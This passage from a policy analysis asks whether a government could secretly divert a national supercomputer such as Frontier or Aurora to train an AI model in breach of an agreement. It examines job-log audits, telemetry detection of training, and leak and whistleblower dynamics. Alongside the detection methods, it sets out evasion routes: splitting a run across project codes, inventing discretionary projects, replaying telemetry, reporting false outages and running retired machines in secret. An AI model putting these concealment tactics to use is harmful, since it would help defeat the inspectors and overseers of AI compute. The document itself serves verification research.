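Many other public datasets exist because researchers need real job histories to test scheduling software. The table combines descriptions by Maiterth and colleagues and by Romero-Ugalde and colleagues with the publishers' own descriptions of three datasets: *NLR HPC Eagle Jobs Data and Additional Energy Metrics* (National Laboratory of the Rockies), *NLR HPC Kestrel Jobs Data* (Clark, Selensky and Menear, 2025), and *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026), which covers a French physics centre.

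| Machine | Period | Jobs | Measurements besides times and sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, Japan | March 2021 to April 2024 | 24 million | Energy, power, arithmetic and memory activity |
| Marconi100, Italy | Within 2020–2022 | 231,238 in a filtered set | Power every 20 seconds |
| Lassen, US | Not established | 1.5 million | Energy and network traffic |
| Adastra, France | 15 days | 30,570 | Average power of each component |
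| Eagle, US | 2019 to 2024 | 13.8 million | Energy and priority level |
| Kestrel, US | August 2023 to December 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| IN2P3, France | 2024 | 44.7 million | Processor time and peak memory |

The number of jobs in a dataset is a poor measure of how much researchers can learn from it. IN2P3's 945 users mostly run small, single-machine jobs, and its main GPU section has only 64 GPUs, so few people would choose it for a large training run. Fugaku's records, from 3,457 users, are much more relevant because they probably include the training of Fugaku-LLM, a Japanese language model. Researchers could test an audit by checking whether someone who knew nothing about the project could find that run in the log.

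Some American universities also share their records. *Fresco* combines data from two Purdue machines, Anvil and Conte, with data from Stampede in Texas. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has released data from its Supercloud cluster, and *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) lists detecting policy violations as one possible use. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) reports that the dataset had grown to more than two million records.

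The table omits Frontier because its job records are proprietary. Its electricity use is public, and *Energy dataset of Frontier supercomputer for waste heat recovery* puts its demand at between 8 and 30 megawatts. High demand month after month would show that Frontier was busy, but not who was using it. The table also includes no machines from Chinese national centres.

### An audit of Aurora

In a hypothetical case, Aurora's operator gives 60% of the machine to a covert training run for three months in spring 2026, and the job log records nodes and hours accurately. An outsider then downloads the log file for 1 January to 16 July 2026.

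Aurora's 10,624 nodes could supply 50.2 million node-hours in those 197 days. The training would use about 14 million of them, or 28%. If an Aurora node does as much useful work as a Frontier node, that is enough for 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

The auditor would start by multiplying each job's nodes by its running time and adding up the results for each award program. The 2026 INCITE awards on Aurora total 29.3 million node-hours for the year, so at an even pace those projects would have used about 15.8 million by 16 July. If the operator had booked the training under INCITE, the total by that date would be around 30 million, more than the awards for the whole year.

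The other programs are harder to check. ALCC's year begins in July, so the file covers parts of two rounds with different awards. Covert training would be easiest to hide in discretionary time. An extra 14 million node-hours would push discretionary use far above its nominal 10%, but discretionary projects took 42% of Aurora's time in its first year of science. The auditor would have good reason to ask Argonne about the excess, but it wouldn't prove that time had been diverted.

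Next, the auditor would group the jobs by project code and add up each project's hours, because the number of jobs can mislead. At IN2P3, Cochard and Simon found that one account submitted 35.7% of the jobs but used only 18.7% of the processor time. The largest 2026 INCITE award on Aurora is 3 million node-hours. Even if that project had already spent its whole award, it would have used only 6% of what the machine could supply by mid-July, so a project with 28% would be obvious.

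Splitting the training among ten projects with 1.4 million node-hours each would get around this check. But INCITE's fact sheets list 36 awards on Aurora for 2026. If the file contained 46 INCITE codes, the auditor would ask about any of the extra ten that weren't 2025 projects still finishing in January. Comparing these counts wouldn't work as well for discretionary projects, which are more numerous and start throughout the year.

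The auditor could also look for the same user code in several large projects, or for long series of back-to-back jobs with identical node counts. Ordinary simulations also produce such series, so this would only help the auditor decide which projects to examine first.

The third check is for missing nodes. For every hour, the auditor would add up the nodes in all running jobs and subtract the total from 10,624. The remaining nodes should have been idle or broken. If the operator had deleted the training jobs from the file, the jobs left in it would, for three months, never use more than about 4,250 nodes at once, while the status file showed a working machine.

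A smaller deletion would be much harder to detect. About 13% of Frontier's available time went unused in 2024, and a hidden run on 3% of a machine would not stand out against that much idle time. Reservations make the problem worse because the logs record a reservation's number only in the rows for jobs run inside it, so a reservation with no recorded jobs does not appear. Argonne published a separate file of reservations for Mira, covering 2013 to 2020, but its catalogue has no such file for Polaris or Aurora.

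Finally, the auditor would compare the totals with figures the operator has reported elsewhere. For Polaris in 2024, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reported about 4.12 million node-hours across the three programs and utilisation of 94.7%. The job file for that year should add up to nearly the same number of node-hours.

The percentage is harder to determine because it depends on which nodes are counted. Cornelius and colleagues report 560 nodes for Polaris, Snyder and colleagues report 520, and the machine's largest queue allows jobs of up to 496.

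| Nodes counted on Polaris | Node-hours in 2024 | Share used by the three programs |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 4.92 million | 84% |
| 520 | 4.57 million | 90% |
| 496 | 4.36 million | 95% |

The last row is close to the reported utilisation, so Argonne probably leaves some nodes out of its calculation, perhaps because they are spares or are used for short tests. An auditor who divided by all 560 nodes would find a tenth of the machine unaccounted for even though nothing was wrong. An operator could hide covert training by moving nodes into a category that nobody counts.

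Anyone checking an accurate log would therefore find a diversion of this size in an afternoon, but the log would be little help in detecting a run that fits within one normal award.

### Recognising training from its measurements

Telemetry could help with these smaller runs because it reflects what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran. Researchers have had good results with it, but mostly under easier conditions than an auditor would face.

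Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested ways to classify 3,430 training jobs of known type in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. Their best method used one minute of GPU measurements to tell 26 kinds of neural network apart with 93% accuracy. It was more accurate with a minute from the middle of a job than with the first minute, when many programs are still loading data. All the jobs were AI training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could tell training apart from a physics simulation.

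Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, came closer to the auditor's problem by testing whether software could distinguish training from other GPU work. They took nine standard measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The software was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training runs as training. It did less well on some runs that the researchers had disguised.

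Even a 3% false-alarm rate would cause trouble on a machine where training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, then at the study's rates the software would flag 99 of them and about 300 other jobs, so three out of four flags would be wrong. An auditor could reduce these errors by looking at whole projects, because a long training run would trigger flags in hundreds of consecutive jobs. But a simulation code that resembled training would also trigger a flag every time it ran.

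The test also included only 65 runs of scientific calculations, such as simulations of many interacting bodies. A national machine runs a far wider range of codes. One of the tested chips is the model Polaris uses, but Frontier has AMD chips and Aurora has Intel ones. Polaris's public telemetry is recorded every five seconds, so it may miss patterns that the software detected in measurements taken every second.

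Coarser data might still narrow the search. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni et al., 2025) reports that memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, limited 81% of jobs on Perlmutter. Among jobs that requested the GPUs with the most memory, 55% never used more than half of it. Training a large language model usually involves heavy arithmetic and nearly fills the memory, so it would probably stand out from most of these jobs. Fugaku's public records also classify jobs by whether memory speed or arithmetic speed limits them.

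Other researchers take their own measurements instead of using the operator's. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) used a single power sensor to identify programs running on a whole rack of computers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia GPU. With five seconds of data, they distinguished between training, the use of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

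*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from a whole site's power use, which rises and falls regularly as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulated power data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Other work with a similar power pattern also triggers the detector.

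The rhythm repeats about once a second, and the method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Published power readings from Polaris and Marconi100 are far too infrequent for that. An outsider using public files can tell that a job used a lot of power but can't see the rhythm that suggests training. To see it, someone would have to install a suitable meter or persuade the operator to publish more frequent measurements.

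Even an auditor who could recognise every training job would still have to deal with authorised AI projects such as AuroraGPT, whose jobs should look like training. Telemetry is most useful when a project claims to do something else and the auditor knows which project a code number stands for.

### When the operator writes the log

The audit so far depends entirely on records that the operator collects, edits and publishes. This matters little if a team of users is behind the diversion, because the operator has no reason to protect them, but it matters a lot if the operator is behind it.

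The operator could delete the training jobs from the job file, but this would leave a gap in the record of what the nodes were doing. Charging the hours to real projects would fill the gap, but members of those projects could compare the file with their own usage if they worked out which project code was theirs. Inventing discretionary projects is probably safest, because no real scientist could contradict their records.

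A forger would also have to keep several sources consistent. GPU measurements that show busy nodes where the job file shows none would expose the forgery, as would a Darshan log whose job number is missing from the file. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could forge the telemetry itself by replaying old measurements from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has tampered with the counters. An operator could also stop publishing one of the files and blame a technical problem.

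Outsiders can make forgery harder by keeping copies of the published files. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility issued an earlier edition of the 2026 Aurora file that ends on 16 May. Its rows should match those for the same dates in the July edition, apart from ordinary corrections. If jobs had changed project or disappeared, someone with both copies could show it. This comparison can catch an operator who alters records after publishing them, but not one who falsifies each record from the start. To detect that, inspectors would need some way to secure the records or check them independently.

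Logs that nobody has falsified also contain errors. Cochard and Simon found 116 jobs that apparently started before they were eligible to run, and an operating-system upgrade inflated the memory figures for many others. A few impossible entries therefore don't prove cheating, and an auditor who treated each one as evidence of it would soon lose credibility.

The delay before publication varies widely. Argonne created the July edition of the Aurora file on the day its data end. The file's two known editions are two months apart, so an outsider could have noticed a three-month training run before it finished. Eagle's laboratory processed the machine's job records every night but published the full set only in March 2026, although the machine's service had ended in 2024. An earlier release, *NREL Eagle supercomputer jobs* (Duplyakin and Menear, 2023), covered the period up to February 2023.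 *Pseudonymized User-Perspective Summit Login Node Data for 2020 and 2021* (Maheshwari, Wilkinson and Ferreira da Silva, 2022) contains hourly snapshots of the users and jobs on Summit, Oak Ridge's previous flagship. It was released four months after the last snapshot and more than two years after the first.

An audit delayed by a year or two could still show that a state had cheated, and the prospect of exposure might deter a government that expected to care about its reputation later. But by then the model would exist, and the government could have copied it anywhere.

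A more basic difficulty is that the code numbers keep outsiders from matching a project's hours to its stated purpose. An outsider can see that project 123456 used 700,000 node-hours, but not that its stated purpose was protein research, and so can't ask a biologist whether that makes sense. The codes protect scientists' privacy, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies asks people not to identify individuals from its scrambled names. Publishing project names while keeping users' names coded would restore much of the missing information, and INCITE already publishes the titles and lead scientists of its projects.

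Some jobs may also be missing for legitimate reasons. Maiterth and colleagues warn that the Marconi100 dataset they used doesn't reflect the machine's full use, because the dataset's creators had filtered the jobs. An auditor who took it for a complete log would think some busy nodes had been idle. The log would look the same if a government had left out a restricted partition. The auditor could measure the gap and ask about it, but if the answer were "restricted work", no outsider could check it.

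Publishing job logs is voluntary. If Argonne stopped releasing its Aurora files halfway through a year, researchers who use them would notice, and inspectors would have a reason to ask why. Oak Ridge has no public job file to withdraw, so it could divert Frontier without prompting that question.

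## Who would notice: users, staff and funders

Oak Ridge keeps Frontier's job records private, so an outsider who suspected a diversion there would depend on what people had noticed and were willing to say. The most likely witnesses are the scientists who use the machine, the staff who run it and the officials who fund it. Suppose again that a covert training run occupies 60% of Frontier from January through June.

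### Users

Abraham and colleagues count 2,072 users on 639 projects at Oak Ridge's computing centre in 2024, although some used its other machines. Each team can follow its usage on a website called myOLCF. Say the climate scientist's project has a typical award of 700,000 node-hours and planned to use half of it by the end of June. The website would show about 140,000 node-hours used instead of 350,000. She would also see her jobs waiting for weeks.

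She could think of several innocent reasons, for example that the machine might be having hardware trouble or other teams might be rushing to finish. She could check for hardware trouble, because the centre automatically notifies users of outages and normally announces regular maintenance at least 72 hours ahead. If the centre said only that demand was unusually high, she could not check this.

A user who notices a problem would naturally ask the centre for help. It handled 3,562 support requests in 2024, and its experts hold office hours twice a week. But these conversations are private, so each team could conclude that it alone had a problem. The operator would face a greater risk of discovery when users talk to one another. Everyone on an approved project belongs to the OLCF User Group, which held ten online meetings in 2024, each with between 65 and 116 people. The centre also holds a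 users' conference every year.

The user group has an elected executive board that meets the centre's staff every month to discuss the centre's resources and policies. Users elect three new members each year to three-year terms. If several members brought the same complaint to one meeting, the staff would need an explanation that convinced all of them. However, two of the four members who began terms in 2024 worked for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which could probably persuade its own employees to drop a complaint more easily than members who work elsewhere. Argonne has a similar body, the User Advisory Council.

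The annual user survey would reveal a diversion more slowly. In 2024 it ran from 9 October to 2 December, and 860 of the 1,637 users who received it replied, rating the centre 4.53 out of 5 on average. A diversion that ended in June would affect the answers, but the Department of Energy would not see them until the autumn at the earliest. The agreed target is 3.5, so satisfaction could fall by a point and the centre would still meet it. The free-text comments might be more useful, since users do mention the queue in them. Oak Ridge created its 24-hour queue for small jobs in response to such feedback.

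Missing research papers would take even longer to notice. The centre's users published 50 papers in high-impact journals in 2024, and a drop in that number a year or two after a diversion could have many causes. A very large project that published nothing would be a better clue, if scientists in its supposed field knew it existed.

Most users could speak freely, because they work for universities and companies and are not sworn to secrecy about queue times. Their main reason for caution is that they will want computing time next year, so many would probably complain to the centre before complaining in public. Users abroad are harder for the American government to silence. In 2024, teams led from Melbourne and from a Saudi university won the two Gordon Bell prizes, the main awards in supercomputing, for work on Frontier. A scientist in Melbourne who lost half a year of work could tell an Australian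 official, but she could report only that the computing time had disappeared.

### Staff

The centre's staff can see who used the computing time. Its accounting system, RATS, tracks node-hours by job, project, program and user, and supplies the data for charts used by the centre's leaders. Anyone with access to those charts would see one project using more of Frontier than all the others together, unless someone falsified the project's records or changed the software. RATS also automatically generates weekly reports for the Department of Energy, so the people who maintain it would have to make those look normal too.

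System engineers would have to attend to the training constantly, because nodes fail during any run of this size and the engineers would have to replace them and restart the training. They also work with others, since preventive maintenance on Frontier requires the agreement of the hardware and software vendors' teams, the centre's own system groups and a council that oversees the machine's use. Staff from HPE, which built Frontier, and AMD, which made its chips, also help run the centre's training events and office hours. A vendor's engineer who saw the same 5,914 nodes busy for months might assume they were running a large simulation or an approved AI project, since both are common.

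Power and cooling engineers would know that the nodes were working hard, though probably not on what, so they would be hard to fool with a story about broken nodes. Security officers know who has an account and which projects have passed the centre's checks on users and export-controlled technology, so a secret team would need their help or false paperwork. Secrecy wouldn't surprise them, because some discretionary projects on Frontier already run in an "enhanced enclave" with stricter protection for sensitive data.

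The scientific liaisons may be the hardest people to deceive. They are staff scientists who work directly with users, and some know the users' projects very well. One INCITE team told the centre that its liaison joins the team's call every week. Another had worked with the same liaison every week for more than four years, and a third had received advice on Frontier's queue and policies. Such a liaison would hear about missing hours within days, see that the explanation made no sense, and know which colleague to ask. But the laboratory pays the liaisons, and users would be more likely to believe the official story if a liaison accepted and repeated it.

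Temporary staff could also notice. *OLCF's 2025 in Review* (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2025) names eleven student interns who spent time at the centre that year, and a student is probably more likely than a manager to ask colleagues what the biggest job on the machine is.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has more than 7,400 employees (*ORNL Overview*, 2026), but most of them work on things like neutron research or materials. The 2024 assessment of its computing centre has 50 named authors, which gives a better sense of how many people know some part of the centre's operations well. The next table gives a rough estimate of how many people would need to know about a secret training run. Nobody has counted such a group, so the estimate rests on judgement about the tasks involved.

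| Group | Why they would have to know | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | Prepares the data and runs the training | 10–30 |
| System, storage and network engineers | Reserve the nodes and deal with failures | 5–15 |
| Accounting staff | Book the hours under a false name | 2–5 |
| Security officers | Approve the accounts and keep others out | 2–5 |
| Managers of the centre and laboratory | Give the orders and answer questions | 4–10 |
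| Government officials | Authorise the run and protect it | 5–15 |
| Total | | 28–80 |

Several dozen more, such as liaisons, support staff and power engineers, would see enough to wonder what was happening. The government could tell most of the people who knew about the training that it was a lawful defence project, so that even fewer would know it broke an agreement.

### Funders

Officials from the Department of Energy's local office and from ASCR, which funds the Oak Ridge centre, have a call with the centre every week. They also receive monthly highlights, quarterly reports, an annual budget review and the annual operational assessment. The weekly calls matter most for catching a diversion in progress, because the 2024 assessment came out in April 2025, ten months after a run ending in June 2024 would have finished. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Center Reports* makes the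 assessments and user surveys public, so people outside the Department can check them.

The assessment measures the centre against targets it has agreed with the Department. These targets are designed to reveal a machine that is broken, idle or unpopular, and Frontier would be neither broken nor idle during a covert training run.

| Measure for 2024 | Target | Result | Likely effect of the covert run |
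|---|---|---|---|
| Time Frontier was available, counting all outages | 85% | 98.49% | None |
| Time available, leaving out planned outages | 90% | 99.81% | None |
| Share of node-hours used by capability jobs | 35% | 57.55% | Rises |
| User satisfaction | 3.5 out of 5 | 4.53 | Falls |
| Problems addressed within three working days | 80% | 97% | May fall |

The centre reports utilisation, though it is not one of the listed targets, and the covert run would raise it. The figure counts every job, including those run by staff and vendors. If the training kept its nodes busy all the time and the rest of Frontier ran as usual, utilisation for the year would rise from 87% to about 91%. An official who looked only at the performance figures might see this as an improvement.

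An operator could also report a false outage without missing its availability targets. From its third year of service, a machine must be available at least 90% of the time. If Frontier's true availability were 98.49%, its 2024 figure, the operator could report an extra month of outages that year and still meet the target. In a month, a training run on the whole machine could reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The electricity bill would help expose a false outage, because a machine that is down for a month should not be using many megawatts. The bill would be much less useful for detecting a training run disguised as science.

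The accounts would give officials a better chance of noticing a covert run. In 2024, Frontier's total use exceeded the combined use of the three main programs by only 3.5 million node-hours. A covert run booked as staff work would add 26 million node-hours to that gap, and anyone who compared the two totals would question the increase. If the operator booked the run as discretionary time instead, the operator would need a plausible project to list, because Oak Ridge and Argonne both list their discretionary projects in an appendix.

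Officials who found something suspicious could ask for the job log and cut the centre's budget if it refused. This only helps if the officials are not part of the scheme, and when the government itself has ordered the diversion, they may be helping to explain it away. Oversight would then fall to people such as members of Congress and the Department's inspector general, who see the centre's work far less often.

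Diversion would be harder to keep secret on the European machines because a host government can't give orders to its partners. If LUMI's Finnish operator took computing time that belonged to Norway or Poland, their officials would have the figures to prove it and wouldn't have to fear Finnish secrecy law at home. They might still prefer to settle the matter quietly, particularly if offered extra hours the following year.

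### What happened to people who mined cryptocurrency

People have secretly used research computers before, to mine cryptocurrency. Mining earns digital coins by performing huge numbers of calculations, so free access to a supercomputer is worth money. Three cases give some idea of how centres discover such misuse.

In February 2014, someone used Harvard's Odyssey research cluster to mine dogecoin. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation* reported that the university had revoked the person's access to its research computers. Nextgov's *Harvard supercomputer exploited to mine Dogecoin* (2014) quotes an internal email in which the assistant dean for research computing described the operation as "consuming significant resources". International Business Times' *Harvard University Student Caught Abusing 14,000-Core Supercomputer to Mine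 Dogecoins* gives the size of the whole cluster, but it is unclear how many cores the miner used, for how long, or how the operation was discovered.

The dean's email to the cluster's users soon reached the student newspaper and then Reddit. A centre that writes to 2,000 scientists to explain why their jobs are slow should likewise expect outsiders to read the explanation.

In February 2018 Russian media reported the arrest of several engineers at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov. They had tried to mine bitcoin on its supercomputer, which could perform about 10^15 operations per second. The machine was meant to stay off the internet, and their attempt to connect it alerted the centre's security department. A team training a model could avoid this mistake by bringing in its data on disks, because training, unlike mining, doesn't need a continuous connection to an outside network.

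The intrusions of May 2020 were larger. Attackers with stolen login details broke into research machines in several European countries, and centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland shut users out while they investigated. The security team of EGI, a European federation of computing centres, linked some of the attacks to mining the cryptocurrency Monero. In at least one case, the mining software ran only at night, presumably so fewer people would notice. It is uncertain how long the attackers had been inside each system, and they may not all have been after cryptocurrency.

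In all three cases the operator was the victim, and its security staff wanted to find the culprit and had full access to the evidence. In a diversion ordered from above, the same staff would be protecting the culprit, so the cases mainly show what would happen to a dishonest team of users. They are also a biased sample, since miners who were never caught don't appear in the news. There is no sign in any of the cases that other scientists uncovered the mining by complaining about lost computing time, though the amounts taken may have been too small for anyone to notice.

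### How long dozens of people can keep a secret

It is tempting to think that somebody would talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to turn that intuition into a formula. He assumed that every person in on a secret has the same small chance of giving it away each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If the number of people stays constant and the individual chance is small, the probability of exposure is approximately:

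L = 1 − exp(−pNt)

L is the probability that the secret has come out after t years, p is the chance that any one person who knows leaks it in a year, and N is the number of people who know. The exact version replaces pN with 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one person leaks it in a given year.

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that had come out and assumed that each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The secrets were PRISM, an American surveillance program that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory.

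| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^-6 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^-6 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^-4 |

The next table applies the lowest and highest of these rates, using the exact formula. The rows for 30 and 80 people roughly match the low and high ends of the estimate for Frontier. The row for 2,000 shows the hypothetical case in which every user knows the secret.

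| People who know | 1 year, lowest rate | 1 year, highest rate | 10 years, lowest rate | 10 years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 7% |
| 80 | 0.03% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 32% | 8% | 98% |

Under the model, a diversion would be unlikely to leak from the inside soon. Even at the highest leak rate, 80 people would have a 98% chance of keeping the secret for a year. Exposure is more likely over a decade, but by then the government would have had its AI model for years.

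Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixes an error in the formula for secrets in which the number of people varies over time. The formula for a constant number is unchanged, so the figures above stand. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applies the corrected version to a group that keeps growing, which would suit a training project that had to bring in more engineers every time something broke. Oddly, the formula never puts the chance of exposure within a year above 63%, however many people know the secret. This limit makes no practical difference for a group of 80.

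The bigger problem is the evidence behind p. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, because nobody can count those that didn't. This makes leaks look more likely than they are. Counting whole institutions makes them look less likely. For PRISM, Grimes used the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000 in order to favour the conspirators, but most of those employees presumably knew nothing about the program. If only 1,000 people knew, the same calculation gives a rate 30 times higher, and a group of 80 would have about a 1% chance of exposure in a year. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out, so I would treat the percentages only as a rough indication that small groups can keep secrets for a year.

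Hagen also observes, following the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. They were insiders who came across wrongdoing they had never agreed to hide. The FBI's Frederic Whitehurst reported fraud he had no part in, and Peter Buxtun learned about the Tuskegee study through his job at the health service. On Frontier, their closest counterparts would be the liaisons and engineers outside the informed group. If a government kept that group small to prevent leaks, more of these people would be left outside it and could discover the diversion by accident.

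Grimes's model fits users even less well, because it counts only people who know the secret and leaves out discovery by anyone else. A scientist whose jobs have stalled has no secret to keep, and she would normally complain about losing something she was promised. If each of 2,000 users independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an illustrative figure) of complaining publicly in a given month, there would be an 86% chance of at least one public complaint that month. In reality, users would not act independently, because a single convincing announcement could satisfy most of them at once.

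A complaint about missing computer time would also not expose covert training unless someone suspected that the time went to AI and found proof. PRISM is a discouraging precedent. According to Hagen, the AT&T technician Mark Klein spoke publicly about the surveillance in 2006, and two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. An AI agreement with inspectors might do better, because inspectors could follow up a vague complaint by asking for records, which newspaper readers could not do.

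### Who could afford to talk

Whether a person with proof comes forward depends partly on what they would lose by doing so. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by revealing it. As the paper notes, Snowden had a lot to lose and spoke anyway, so the reward can be something other than money or safety.

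Oak Ridge's staff work for UT-Battelle, the contractor that manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy. American law bars federal contractors from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to recipients such as an inspector general or a member of Congress. It gives much less protection to someone who goes to a newspaper or a foreign inspector. If the government has classified the training run, telling either one could be a crime. Drake used official channels before he turned to a reporter, and the government prosecuted him. An engineer deciding whether to report a diversion would probably know about cases like his.

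Classifying a run would therefore be most effective at silencing the people with the best evidence, since the users who could speak freely would know little. A liaison might be an exception if she had worked out what was happening from ordinary records and had never signed anything about the project. She would still risk her job and possibly her security clearance.

Since 2021, a European Union directive has required member states to protect people, including staff of private companies, who report breaches of EU law in many fields. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and breaking an international AI agreement would not necessarily breach EU law. A treaty could close that gap by requiring each party to protect anyone who reported a violation to the inspectors, though the inspectors would find it difficult to enforce this against a government that was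 already cheating.

Reporting a diversion is much riskier in a closed state. China's revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, requires organisations to guard "work secrets" as well as formal state secrets, and the authorities control the courts and the press. An engineer at a Chinese centre who reported a diversion could expect prison, and her family might suffer too. Users would also have reason to be careful about complaining publicly, especially if the centre had told them the missing time was serving a national priority. Foreign governments could offer money and a new home to anyone who brought proof, but that person would first have to get out of the country.

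How much an inspector can infer from silence depends on how freely people can speak. If a conspiracy would be easy to expose and no one exposes it, that is some reason to doubt that it exists. Six months without a complaint from Frontier's users, many of them foreign and free to talk, would be fairly good evidence that no one had taken most of the machine. The same silence would be almost worthless as evidence at a centre whose users were all citizens of a closed state.

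## When governments have openly reassigned shared machines

A lack of complaints from users is evidence against covert training only if the operator has to hide the missing computing hours from them. A government can instead take over a shared machine openly and give a reason most people accept. The scientists then know why their jobs have stopped and have nothing odd to report.

In the covert run on 60% of Frontier, the cheating state had to hide the use itself. If a state openly reassigns a machine, everyone knows who has it, and the state only has to hide what the new users run on it. Several governments have openly reassigned or reserved computing time since 2020. None of these cases was a diversion, because the governments had no AI agreement to break, but they give an idea of how much explanation people expect.

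### How a machine normally leaves service

Summit's retirement is a good baseline. The SummitPLUS program had given the machine one extra year, so its users knew when they applied that the end was near. OLCF repeated the closing date in notices to users and published a timeline that left them time to copy their data elsewhere. The performance figures that Abraham and colleagues give for Summit stop on 15 November 2024. (Shankar (2025), in *Two Decades of Leadership*, dates the end to 2025, perhaps because clearing up took until then.)

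Users had a long warning and a faster machine to move to, so few had reason to complain. Many more would if a machine were withdrawn suddenly and not replaced.

Retiring a machine could provide cover for covert training. Summit had 27,648 GPUs with a combined peak of about 3.5 × 10^18 16-bit operations per second. At 30% of that peak, it could have reached the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 11 days and 10^25 FLOP in under four months. If a government retired such a machine on schedule but secretly kept it running for a few months, it would displace no users, because they would already have left. Anyone who checked the electricity bill would see that the machine was still running, so an inspector should ask to see a retired machine switched off and taken apart.

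### Emergencies

Governments reassigned shared machines fastest during the COVID-19 pandemic. The White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on 22 March 2020, 11 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Federal laboratories, universities and companies such as IBM and Google offered time on their machines. Experts reviewed proposals as they arrived, and the consortium listed its projects on a public website.

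The consortium needed only a small part of Summit. According to OLCF's *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2021*, ALCC and the discretionary program allocated over 1 million Summit hours to the consortium that year. If these were node-hours, they were about 2.5% of what Summit's 4,608 nodes could supply in a year. Each program had roughly 20% of the available hours, so the two could provide this time without reducing INCITE's 60%.

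Even this small share would be useful to someone diverting a machine. A million node-hours on Summit, again at 30% of peak, provide about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the draft treaty's ban threshold. Officials wouldn't need new powers to award them, because ALCC already covers responses to national emergencies.

In Japan, RIKEN and the science ministry opened part of Fugaku to pandemic research in April 2020, while engineers were still installing the machine. The best-known project simulated how droplets spread from a cough and how well masks stop them, and the Japanese press covered its results widely. The research took away no computing time that ordinary users already had, because regular service did not begin until March 2021.

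People will accept an emergency as a reason to reassign a shared machine only if they can see that it is real. In 2020 the pandemic was obvious, and the scientists involved wanted to publish quickly. A government that invented a crisis, or prolonged a real one to keep the computing time, would have to explain why no virologist or hurricane forecaster had produced any results with that time. An emergency is therefore a reasonable cover for using part of a machine for a few weeks, but a poor one for a whole year.

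### Priority for users who come first

The UK government chose a priority user for its AI supercomputer before anyone had built the machine. UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a press release of 2 November 2023, promised the new institute priority access to Isambard-AI in Bristol. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The grant that paid for the machine had started a month earlier, and its terms, in BriCS's *Schedule 4*, already included the institute's predecessor among the intended users. (BriCS is the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which operates the machine.)

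Everyone who has applied to use Isambard-AI has applied for the time the government left over. Because applicants never had a larger share to lose, reserving time from the start probably causes fewer complaints than any other way of taking it on a shared machine.

The government was open about the arrangement but vague about its size. The science ministry's *UK Compute Roadmap* (DSIT, July 2025) promised "dedicated tracks" for the AI Security Institute and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, with each deciding how to use its own capacity. Ministers also told the UK Parliament about the dedicated access. The institute's website advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but that is the value of the whole national program, and it is unclear what fraction of Isambard-AI the institute controls.

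Start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI Unit can each receive up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of the same kind as Alps, so the largest award is about 2% of its annual capacity. At the rate Apertus achieved, that would be enough for 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the draft treaty would allow for any training run.

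These awards also show how quickly a machine's official purpose can widen. The original grant terms, in BriCS's *Schedule 1*, rule out commercial use and require researchers to share useful results with the public. Within about two years, the UK government was offering the machine to start-ups, and its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025) listed defence and national security among four priority areas. The government may have amended the terms or interpreted them to allow these uses, but either way the change was public and drew little reaction.

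Isambard-AI users would find it hard to ask the right person about missing time. BriCS's *Applying for Access* explains that outside bodies award all the main allocations and that the centre isn't allowed to extend them. Staff refer extension requests to the awarding body, which for most academic users is UK Research and Innovation. Staff in Bristol can see what is running, but the officials who decide who gets time don't watch the machine. At Oak Ridge, a user can ask the same centre what is running and who gets time.

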